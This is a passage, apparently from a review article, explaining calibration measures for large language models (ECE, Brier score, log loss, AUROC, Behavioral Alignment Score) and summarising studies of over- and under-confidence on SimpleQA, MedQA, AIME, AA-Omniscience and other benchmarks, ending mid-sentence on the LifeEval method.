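The problem also affects comparisons between confidence signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) has usable stated confidence for 1,166 items and agreement among repeated answers for 2,451. It compares the signals only on the 842 items for which every signal is available, so that the questions are the same for each.

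### The signed gap and ECE

Let N be the number of graded answers, cᵢ the confidence in answer i, and zᵢ its grade, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The signed gap is:

signed gap = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)

To calculate ECE, researchers sort the answers into groups (or *bins*) of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For bin k, nₖ is the number of answers, accₖ the share that are right and confₖ the average confidence:

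ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

The absolute value stops over-confidence in one bin from cancelling under-confidence in another, so ECE is never smaller than the size of the signed gap. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction, but ECE doesn't show whether the error is over-confidence or under-confidence.

Suppose half of a model's answers have 70% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other half have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, so the signed gap is 0. Confidence and accuracy differ by 20 points in each half, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

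ECE can also miss errors that cancel. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer. Half of the questions are easy, and it gets all of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 60% right. All the answers fall into one bin, with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy, so ECE is 0. Yet the model is under-confident by 20 points on the easy questions and over-confident by 20 on the hard ones. Calculating ECE separately for the easy and hard questions would reveal both errors.

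### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss judge each answer separately, so they need no bins. Lower is better for both:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [zᵢ × ln cᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) × ln(1 − cᵢ)]

A wrong answer with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.30 to the log-loss sum. At 99% confidence, the figures are 0.98 and 4.61. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit and is infinite for a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

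Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is p and the model states s, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (s − p)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for misstating p. ECE is not a proper scoring rule because, as Wang, Luo and colleagues point out, a model can get an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

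The Brier score and log loss depend on more than calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a poor Brier score on questions where it is right about half the time. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing confidence measures on the same answers.

### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer i has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer j, with ties counting half:

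AUROC = P(cᵢ > cⱼ) + ½ × P(cᵢ = cⱼ)

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The percentages given earlier for how often a signal ranked a right answer above a wrong one are AUROC values.

The risk-coverage curve describes what happens when a user keeps only the answers whose confidence is at least t:

coverage(t) = number of answers with cᵢ ≥ t, divided by N

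risk(t) = number of wrong answers with cᵢ ≥ t, divided by the number of answers with cᵢ ≥ t

Plotting risk against coverage for every confidence threshold t gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) is the average risk. If confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones well, risk falls as the user becomes more selective.

As Kim and Kang note, AUROC and AURC use only the order of the confidence scores, so neither can detect over-confidence. AURC also depends heavily on accuracy. If a model's confidence doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones, its AURC is about equal to its error rate, so a more accurate model can have a better AURC even if its confidence is no more informative.

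The table applies these measures to the two examples above. "Crossed" is the model that is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%. "Uniform" is the model whose confidence is always 80%. The "corrected" columns show the scores if confidence equalled the accuracy of each half.

| Measure | Crossed | Crossed, corrected | Uniform | Uniform, corrected |
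|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Log loss | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The Brier score, log loss and AUROC improve when the uniform model starts to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, while the signed gap and ECE stay at zero.

### The limits of ECE

Müller and colleagues argue against relying on ECE alone because instruction-tuned models' confidence scores bunch near the top of the scale. When the scores hardly vary, ECE depends mainly on the model's accuracy. A model that always gives 95% has an ECE of 2 points on questions where it is right 93% of the time and 45 points where it is right half the time, even though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

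Müller and colleagues illustrate this with two *calibration plots* from their own results. These plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. In one plot, accuracy clearly rises with confidence. In the other, accuracy has no meaningful relationship to confidence, yet ECE is lower and AUROC is only slightly worse. They therefore recommend publishing calibration plots and other measures alongside ECE.

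They describe the uninformative scores as poorly calibrated for individual answers, though the problem is that such scores lack discrimination. Their practical point still holds, because a low ECE of this kind disappears once the questions become harder.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports a case in which ECE and the Brier score rank two confidence signals differently. On the 842 shared questions, 28% of the answers were right. Stated confidence, after a statistical correction, had the better ECE, at 3.3 points compared with 6.8 for agreement among repeated answers. But agreement had the better Brier score, at 0.147 compared with 0.171.

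The paper explains this by splitting the Brier score into parts:

Brier score ≈ reliability − resolution + a(1 − a)

Here, a is overall accuracy. *Reliability* is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so lower is better. *Resolution* measures how much accuracy differs between bins, so higher is better. Stated confidence had better reliability than agreement (0.002 against 0.008), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032). The corrected stated confidence had a low ECE because it was always close to the overall accuracy of 28%.

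The number of bins also affects how methods compare. The paper also tested a probe, which estimates confidence from a model's internal activity. With ten bins, the probe and stated confidence had almost the same ECE (3.4 points for the probe and 3.3 for stated confidence), but with fifteen the probe looked clearly worse (5.0 and 3.7).

Bins with few answers also add error by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to ten answers, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average. ECE counts deviations in either direction as miscalibration, so it tends to be too high in small samples. Very wide bins can make ECE too low. If 70% and 90% fell into the same bin, the crossed example would have an ECE of 0.

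### Confidence bunched at round numbers

These problems are worse because models tend to state the same few numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Values such as 80% and 90% lie on the boundaries between ten equal bins, so the result can depend on which bin a program puts them in. Müller and colleagues avoided this for agreement among ten answers. That agreement can only take values such as 0.1 and 0.2, so they centred the bins on those values.

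Bunching of confidence scores affects ranking less. AUROC stayed fairly high in *Rescaling confidence*, since even a few distinct scores can separate strong answers from weak ones. But users have few thresholds to choose from.

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, which requires choosing a label rather than writing an answer. The model used eight distinct confidence values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its classifications left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because no confidence threshold gave a rejection rate between the two.

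These jumps can also distort the scoring. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected, averaged over four classification tests. Some researchers join the few available points with straight lines, as if a user could choose a threshold between them. Joining the points with steps reflects the real choices. Agreement among four repeated answers scored 0.808 with straight lines, the best of five methods, but 0.683 with steps, the worst. Token probability has many distinct values and scored 0.723 both ways.

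One remedy is to weight each possible digit of the stated confidence by its token probability, which gives an average instead of a single round figure. This produced at least 630 distinct values on each test, giving a user more thresholds for rejecting answers. On the movie reviews, a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. But calibration barely improved, with ECE falling from 23.5 to 23.4 points.

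### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Unlike the measures described so far, Wu and colleagues' Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is based on what a user loses by trusting a wrong answer. It models a user who can accept a model's answer or go without one. A right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t / (1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more cautious users. A wrong answer scores −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9.

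If the probability that the answer is right is p, the expected value of accepting it is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t, so the user should accept answers whose probability of being right is above t. The user doesn't know p, so they accept an answer when the model's stated confidence s is at least t.

BAS averages the outcome over all values of t from 0 to 1, with equal weight. Users with t above s decline the answer and get 0, so only values of t from 0 to s count. A right answer is worth 1 to each of those users, which adds up to s. For a wrong answer, the total is:

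−∫₀ˢ t / (1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

A right answer therefore scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). Higher scores are better. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%.

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). Its derivative with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero when s = p. The expected score is therefore highest when the model states the true probability, so BAS is a proper scoring rule, like log loss and the Brier score.

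BAS usually penalizes over-confidence more than under-confidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right but states 95%. Its expected score is −0.25, whereas stating 60% would give 0.23, so it loses 0.48. If it has a 95% chance of being right but states 60%, its expected score is 0.55 instead of 0.80, a loss of 0.25. Both errors are 35 percentage points, and under the Brier score each increases the expected penalty by 0.12.

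Wu and colleagues contrast BAS with log loss, which they describe as symmetric. Log loss is symmetric only for mirror-image errors, such as stating 95% when the truth is 60% and stating 5% when it is 40%. The penalty for each of those is 0.56 under log loss, compared with 0.48 and 0.07 under BAS. For the two errors in the previous paragraph, the log loss penalties are 0.56 and 0.33, so log loss is asymmetric there too.

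The asymmetry comes from averaging over all users, including very cautious ones, and a particular user may have the opposite preference. A user with t = 0.7, who loses 2.3 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, loses 0.33 per question by accepting the answers that are right 60% of the time but stated as 95%, and 0.83 by declining those that are right 95% of the time but stated as 60%. At t = 0.9 the losses are 3.0 and 0.5. Under-confidence causes the larger loss for anyone with t between 0.6 and 0.775, and below 0.6 neither error changes what the user does.

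BAS also assumes that having no answer does no harm. This is reasonable if the user can easily look elsewhere, but less so when delay is harmful.

Wu and colleagues weight some values of t more than others to suit different uses. They prove that stating the true probability remains the best policy as long as all the weights are positive. For safety-critical uses, they suggest a weight of 3t², which emphasizes cautious users. A weight of 2(1 − t) emphasizes less cautious users and makes the penalty for misstating p as s equal to (s − p)², as in the Brier score. Choosing between BAS and the Brier score is therefore partly a choice about which users to give more weight.

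BAS can distinguish between models with similar ECE and AURC. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same ECE and AURC, but Llama scored −2.97 on BAS and Mistral scored −1.26. Llama scored lower because more of its wrong answers had confidence close to 100%.

Because of that sensitivity, a wrong answer with 100% confidence would score minus infinity. Wu and colleagues therefore lower 100% confidence to 99.99%, which makes the score for a wrong answer −8.2. Lowering it to 99.9999% would make the score −12.8. In Xiong and colleagues' arithmetic test, GPT-4 always stated 100% confidence and was right 93.6% of the time. Its BAS would be 0.41 with the first limit and 0.12 with the second. Models often state 100%, so this arbitrary choice of limit can affect their scores more than real differences between them do.

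## Over-confidence on hard factual questions

Some of the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy in written answers come from SimpleQA, the set of short questions that includes the Rosenblatt Award example. Human annotators wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions in the set are faulty, far too few to explain gaps of 50 points or more.

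The questions also had to be hard for language models. While writing a question, the annotator saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong.

Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI models for a best guess and a percentage confidence in it. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it. They also asked each question 100 times and used the share of the most common answer as another measure of confidence. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, this share roughly matched accuracy, so its over-confidence was mainly in the percentages it stated. The match may be partly luck, because the researchers grouped answers by exact wording, which lowers the share of any answer that appears in several forms.

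### Twelve models on three tests

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing twelve models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. They used *direct elicitation*, asking for both an answer and a confidence in one prompt. They did the same with MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and with the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition with whole-number answers and no answer options. The table shows accuracy in percent, ECE in percentage points, and, in the last column, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), for which higher is better.

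| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | MedQA accuracy | MedQA ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9 | 52.7 | 92.1 | 2.6 | 66.7 | 17.6 | −0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6 | 49.0 | 91.8 | 3.3 | 65.0 | 24.2 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 73.8 | −1.30 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0 | 58.5 | 91.0 | 2.6 | 75.0 | 7.2 | −0.66 |
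| Grok-3 | 32.9 | 60.1 | 91.0 | 5.9 | 55.0 | 26.8 | −0.90 |
| Mistral Large | 28.7 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 11.1 | 43.3 | 44.0 | −1.09 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6 | 60.8 | 86.9 | 4.4 | 85.0 | 5.9 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | 68.1 | 84.0 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 52.8 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2 | 68.8 | 84.8 | 6.4 | 30.0 | 54.8 | −1.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9 | 84.2 | 79.8 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 81.4 | −3.86 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9 | 82.6 | 80.0 | 11.4 | 5.0 | 62.5 | −1.63 |
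| Phi-4 | 8.5 | 84.1 | 80.8 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 84.7 | −3.63 |

On SimpleQA, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 49.0 to 84.2 points. On MedQA, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B had an ECE of only 2.6. ECE includes both over-confidence and under-confidence, but under-confidence can't add more points than the percentage of answers that are right, so at least 75 of GPT-4o-mini's 84.2 points on SimpleQA must come from over-confidence.

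Each model's average confidence can be estimated from the accuracy and ECE in the table. It can't be higher than their sum, and it equals that sum if the model is over-confident at every confidence level, which is roughly the pattern on SimpleQA. By this estimate, Grok-3 (32.9% accuracy, ECE 60.1) and GPT-4o-mini (8.9%, ECE 84.2) both stated about 93% confidence on average, although Grok-3 got nearly four times as many questions right.

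DeepSeek-V3.2 (17.6% accuracy, ECE 49.0) and GPT-oss-120B (12.0% accuracy, ECE 58.5) were less accurate than Grok-3 but had a lower ECE because they stated lower confidence, averaging about 67% and 71%.

Wu and colleagues find that larger and more accurate models tend to have better calibrated confidence. On SimpleQA, this is partly because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Eight of the twelve models have an estimated average confidence between 87% and 94%, so the differences in ECE among them mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

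The exact figures also depend on the set-up. GPT-4o got 21.4% right here but 38.2% in the original SimpleQA paper, and the sample of questions can't explain a difference that large. The model version, the prompt or the grading could. With 38.2% accuracy and the same confidence, GPT-4o's ECE would have been about 54 instead of 70.5. The prompt affects confidence too, since asking for several candidate answers at once reduced the over-confidence.

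Llama 3.3's BAS is much lower than Mistral Medium's, despite their similar ECE, because Llama gave more wrong answers with confidence close to 100%. Such answers affect BAS much more than ECE. For example, if a model raised its confidence from 90% to 100% (scored as 99.99%) on a quarter of the questions, all of which it got wrong, its BAS would fall by 1.70, about the difference between these two models, while its ECE would rise by only 2.5 points. Slightly lower confidence on the other answers would cancel the rise in ECE.

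### Format, difficulty and selection

DeepSeek-R1's ECE was 52.7 on SimpleQA and 2.6 on MedQA. This gap may reflect difficulty and question selection as well as format. The model answered 29.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 92.1% for MedQA, and SimpleQA's questions were selected with a filter that favours questions that models fail. SimpleQA also requires written answers, while MedQA lists options.

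The AIME results are evidence against format as the main cause. The models had to write their answers, yet Grok-3 Mini and GPT-oss-120B, which solved most of the problems, had ECEs of 5.9 and 7.2. GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the same problems and had an ECE of 73.8, slightly worse than on SimpleQA. The AIME is a competition for people, and its problems were not selected for being hard for language models, so severe over-confidence can occur without that kind of selection. The figures are imprecise because there were only 60 problems, and mathematics may differ from factual recall.

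Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested the effect of format more directly by giving nine models the same factual questions in two forms. In one, the model wrote an answer and stated its confidence. In the other, it chose from the right answer and three *distractors*, plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from SimpleQA, FaVIQ (a set of intermediate difficulty based on questions people really asked) and the easier TriviaQA. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ECE in percentage points.

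| Model | SimpleQA, written | SimpleQA, options | FaVIQ, written | FaVIQ, options | TriviaQA, written | TriviaQA, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 / 45.0 | 73.4 / 3.7 | 56.2 / 31.5 | 81.4 / 3.6 | 89.7 / 7.1 | 95.6 / 8.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4 / 61.2 | 65.4 / 16.5 | 54.8 / 35.7 | 80.1 / 6.2 | 90.4 / 2.5 | 95.4 / 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 / 75.0 | 47.4 / 32.0 | 47.2 / 42.6 | 69.7 / 16.1 | 81.1 / 10.4 | 87.8 / 6.5 |
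| Llama 3 70B | 12.7 / 76.0 | 55.8 / 23.9 | 45.0 / 46.3 | 72.9 / 13.9 | 82.9 / 7.0 | 91.4 / 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7 / 63.1 | 50.3 / 28.5 | 39.1 / 49.9 | 67.9 / 21.8 | 77.9 / 14.1 | 86.9 / 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 / 79.9 | 44.6 / 36.7 | 36.3 / 53.2 | 60.1 / 26.7 | 75.5 / 15.3 | 81.4 / 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8 / 81.0 | 44.0 / 36.1 | 30.9 / 58.7 | 58.5 / 28.2 | 67.4 / 22.1 | 78.9 / 11.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5 / 79.9 | 45.6 / 36.7 | 35.8 / 58.1 | 59.0 / 30.0 | 70.1 / 23.0 | 81.6 / 10.7 |
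| QwQ-32B | 7.6 / 68.0 | 51.7 / 25.3 | 38.3 / 53.0 | 68.5 / 20.0 | 75.0 / 15.8 | 88.1 / 4.2 |

Chhikara took the idea of listing answer options from psychology, where people become less over-confident when they consider alternatives to their first answer. On SimpleQA, listing options reduced ECE by 35 to 52 points, but accuracy also rose by 38 to 45 points, which accounts for most of the improvement. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy plus ECE was 83 with written answers and 79 with options, so its average confidence probably changed little. It mainly got more questions right, because one of the options was always correct. A user can't apply this remedy without already knowing the correct answer to include.

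Answer format may still affect calibration independently of accuracy. GPT-4o-mini got about 47% right both on SimpleQA with options and on FaVIQ with written answers, but its ECE was 32.0 on SimpleQA and 42.6 on FaVIQ. The difference of about 11 points is only a rough estimate of the effect of format, because the two sets contain different questions.

Difficulty has a much larger effect. With written answers on both benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 8.5% on SimpleQA to 81.1% on TriviaQA, and its ECE fell from 75.0 to 10.4. Its average confidence, by the same estimate as before, rose much less, from about 83% to 92%.

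Chhikara also reports that large models can become worse calibrated on easier questions. This refers to GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on TriviaQA, where listing the options raised accuracy but also raised ECE, from 7.1 to 8.3 and from 2.5 to 4.8 respectively. In the table, large models were no worse calibrated on TriviaQA than on SimpleQA.

The explanation offered, that the options inflated the models' confidence, can't fully account for GPT-4o's ECE of 8.3 points. GPT-4o got 95.6% right with options, and over-confidence can't contribute more points to ECE than the percentage of answers that are wrong, here about 4.4. At least 3.8 points must therefore come from under-confidence.

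### How much selection exaggerates the problem

Choosing questions that models fail can make a well-calibrated model look over-confident. Suppose four models each give 80% confidence to every answer and are each right on 80% of a large pool of questions. If their errors are independent, all four are right on 41% of the pool. If those questions are removed, each model is right on only 66% of the rest and appears over-confident by 14 points. If the four models instead always fail on the same questions, only those questions remain, so each model's accuracy is 0% and it appears over-confident by 80 points.

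SimpleQA's questions were filtered this way, although its annotators also tried to write hard questions. The effect should be strongest for the GPT-4 models used in the filter and weaker for models that make different mistakes. As a check, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models, which also did badly, so the questions are hard for more than one company's models. That check doesn't remove the selection effect, because models trained on similar text may share errors.

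Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. Where several questions relied on the same web page, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Finally, they dropped 73 questions that all the leading models could answer.

Haas and colleagues measure how each step changed the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In this test, F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. Removing ambiguous questions and repairing the reference answers raised the score from 54.0 to 58.4, and dropping the 73 easy questions then lowered it to 55.6.

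The thirteen models tested had nearly the same average score on the old and new sets, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 lost 3.5 to 4.4 points. This is what one would expect if selection lowers scores most for the models used as filters and their close relatives. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, even though its predecessor was also a filter. These differences come from further filtering questions that were already hard, so they don't measure the effect of the original selection.

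A test of software knowledge called SimpleDevQA shows a similar pattern. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Evaluation*, built its 5,529 questions from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. They classed a question as easy if GPT-4o and three other models all answered it correctly, and as difficult otherwise. On the difficult questions, GPT-4o got 61.9% right, while the older and generally weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo got 67.7%. A likely reason is that GPT-4o's errors, but not GPT-3.5 Turbo's, were used to select the difficult questions, though the questions' origin in ChatGPT conversations may also have helped GPT-3.5 Turbo.

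Zhang and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it for every model they evaluated this way. They show this in a calibration plot without giving ECE, so the gap is hard to compare with SimpleQA. The result still extends the finding of over-confidence from trivia to questions people ask at work.

The way SimpleQA's questions were selected probably makes its figures worse than they would be for a random set of equally obscure questions, especially for GPT-4o, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the over-confidence. FaVIQ's questions were not chosen because these models failed them, and ECE with written answers was still between 31.5 and 58.7 points. The better explanation is that models often state high confidence whether or not they know the answer, and they don't know the answers to most SimpleQA questions.

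### Popular wrong answers

Chhikara opens with a model that answered the Rosenblatt Award question with "Geoffrey Hinton" and a confidence of 93%. The correct answer was Michio Sugeno, who is much less famous than Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. One possible reason for such errors is that models easily produce a famous name when it fits the context, and this ease raises their confidence in the answer.

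Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for this pattern in questions about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the person or place. To measure how closely the subject of a question and the model's answer are associated, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

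Depending on the set of questions, about 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer. The pattern was clearest for birthplaces, where the typical wrong city had pages in 186 languages and the typical right one in 75. Many of these errors named the same few cities. For films, however, the typical wrong director was less popular than the right one, with pages in 5 languages compared with 21.

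The link with confidence is more consistent, at least for films and songs. Among GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers, the correlation between confidence and how strongly the answer was associated with the question's subject was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after allowing for the popularity of the subject and the answer. In the open models it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and it did not weaken as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. For birthplaces there was almost no correlation, perhaps because very few articles mention both a given player and a given city.

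These correlations do not show that popularity causes over-confidence. Part of the link may come from the measure, because averaging over tokens raises the confidence score of names with predictable endings, as in the example of Hiroshi Inose. Ni and colleagues did not use stated confidence, so their results can't show whether popularity also explains a written confidence such as "93%".

### What is known about newer models

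The newest model in Wu and colleagues' comparison is DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, and the newest in Chhikara's is Llama 4 Scout, from early 2025. Both studies tested models at least a generation behind those in use at the end of 2026. Meyer and colleagues found small calibration errors for the newer Claude Sonnet 5, but it got more than 90% of their trivia questions right, so their result doesn't show whether newer models are over-confident on hard questions.

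Higher accuracy limits how over-confident a model can be. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.9% for GPT-5. Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 100% confidence in every answer, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by only about 45 points, compared with GPT-4o-mini's gap of 84. Haas and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the actual gap could be anywhere below 45 points. They also found that models with tools such as web search answer almost every question correctly, so the results without tools apply only to what a model can recall.

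Later tests also use questions chosen for their difficulty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes factual questions that reflect the interests of many users and have answers in Wikipedia, but its creators kept only those that remained challenging for models. A high error rate on such questions is weak evidence of how often users will get wrong answers to everyday questions.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, cover models up to GPT-5.1, using 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They told each model to answer only if it was confident. Their *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right, including those it declined:

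hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + declined)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't use confidence. A model that answers every question, gets 30% right and 70% wrong, and states 30% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that declines most questions and states 100% confidence in its other answers can have a low hallucination rate and still be badly over-confident.

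GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that about 49% of GPT-5's responses were wrong, compared with 22% of Haiku's. Excluding partly right answers, GPT-5 was right on about 44% of the questions it answered and Haiku on about 42%. If both had stated 80% confidence in those answers, they would have been almost equally over-confident, despite very different hallucination rates.

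The test offers indirect evidence about confidence. A model that could judge its chance of being right, and answered only when that chance was above 50%, should give more right answers than wrong ones. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested did so. The others may have overestimated what they knew or answered despite their doubts. To tell which, researchers would need to ask the models how confident they were in each answer.

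## Under-confidence on easy questions and the effect of difficulty

The tests in the previous section were mostly hard for the models. On easy questions a model can make the opposite error and state a confidence well below its accuracy. Psychologists call over-confidence on hard questions and under-confidence on easy ones the *hard-easy effect*, and they described it in people decades before anyone looked for it in language models. As Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) recount in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people answering two-option general-knowledge questions were over-confident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and under-confident on sets where they got more. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, similarly describe people overestimating their own performance on difficult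 tasks and underestimating it on easy ones.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues looked for the effect in five reasoning models and six chat models, the newest from 2025, and preregistered their main analyses. The rows below show the eleven models' mean results on each set. The overall figures given earlier, 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, come from the paper and are not plain averages of these rows.

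| Question set | Task | Questions kept | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Signed gap (points) | Models under-confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia, four options | 995 | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5 | 10 of 11 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension, four options | 173 | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12 | 10 of 11 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10 | 1 of 11 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic problems, five options | 86 | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25 | 1 of 11 |
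| LifeEval | Predicting an age at death | 751 | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7 | 4 of 11 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 1,790 | 52.1 | 68.9 | +17 | 0 of 11 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the exception on both SciQ and SAT-EN, where it was over-confident by 2 to 3 points. The HaluEval row provides little evidence about the effect of difficulty, because the researchers supplied the answers and so fixed the share that was correct.

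The LSAT-AR average combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95% to 97% of the logic problems right, while the other seven models got 29% to 45%. Average confidence was 94% in the first group and 78% in the second. The groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence, so the weaker group was over-confident by 41 points and the stronger group was slightly under-confident. Because both groups answered the same questions, this is some of the best evidence in the study that difficulty for the particular model matters, not just the subject or wording.

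BoolQ fits the pattern less well, because the models got 82% of its questions right but were still over-confident by 10 points. Part of that gap may come from the test itself. Eight of the eleven models scored between 82% and 87%, which can happen when some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. The models also stated only one number for their answer on BoolQ, whereas they gave a probability for every option on SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR. Considering the alternatives may lower a model's confidence in its top choice, which could explain some of the under-confidence on SciQ and SAT-EN.

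OpenAI's o3 differed from the other models. Its average confidence was 83% on BoolQ, 83% on SciQ and 82% on LSAT-AR, while its accuracy was 86%, 98% and 97%, respectively. It was under-confident on all three datasets, by 3 to 15 percentage points, mostly because its confidence barely changed across them.

The under-confidence on these sets also appears in the confidence that models state. For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, Michael and colleagues could also obtain token probabilities, which tended to be higher than the stated confidence. They caution that these probabilities are hard to interpret, because a model that has just written "the answer should be C" in its working will assign a very high probability to C.

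The researchers excluded 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". These replies probably came with low confidence, so excluding them may hide some appropriate caution, but they were a tiny share of some 80,000 replies. The researchers lost more data by keeping only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form. That rule and the other exclusions cut LSAT-AR from 230 questions to 86. If the lost questions were harder than average, as seems likely, the models were probably more over-confident on the full set than on the questions kept.

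### LifeEval: difficulty that can be calculated

SciQ and LSAT-AR differ in subject as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses a single age at death, then states its confidence that the guess is within a given radius (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the true age. For a man who has lived to at least 25, a model might guess 78 and state 35% confidence that this is within 5 years of the true age.

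The researchers calculate the actual chance from US Social Security life tables. For each age i, these tables give q(i), the probability that someone who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. If the model guesses age k with radius r, the chance that the guess is close enough is:

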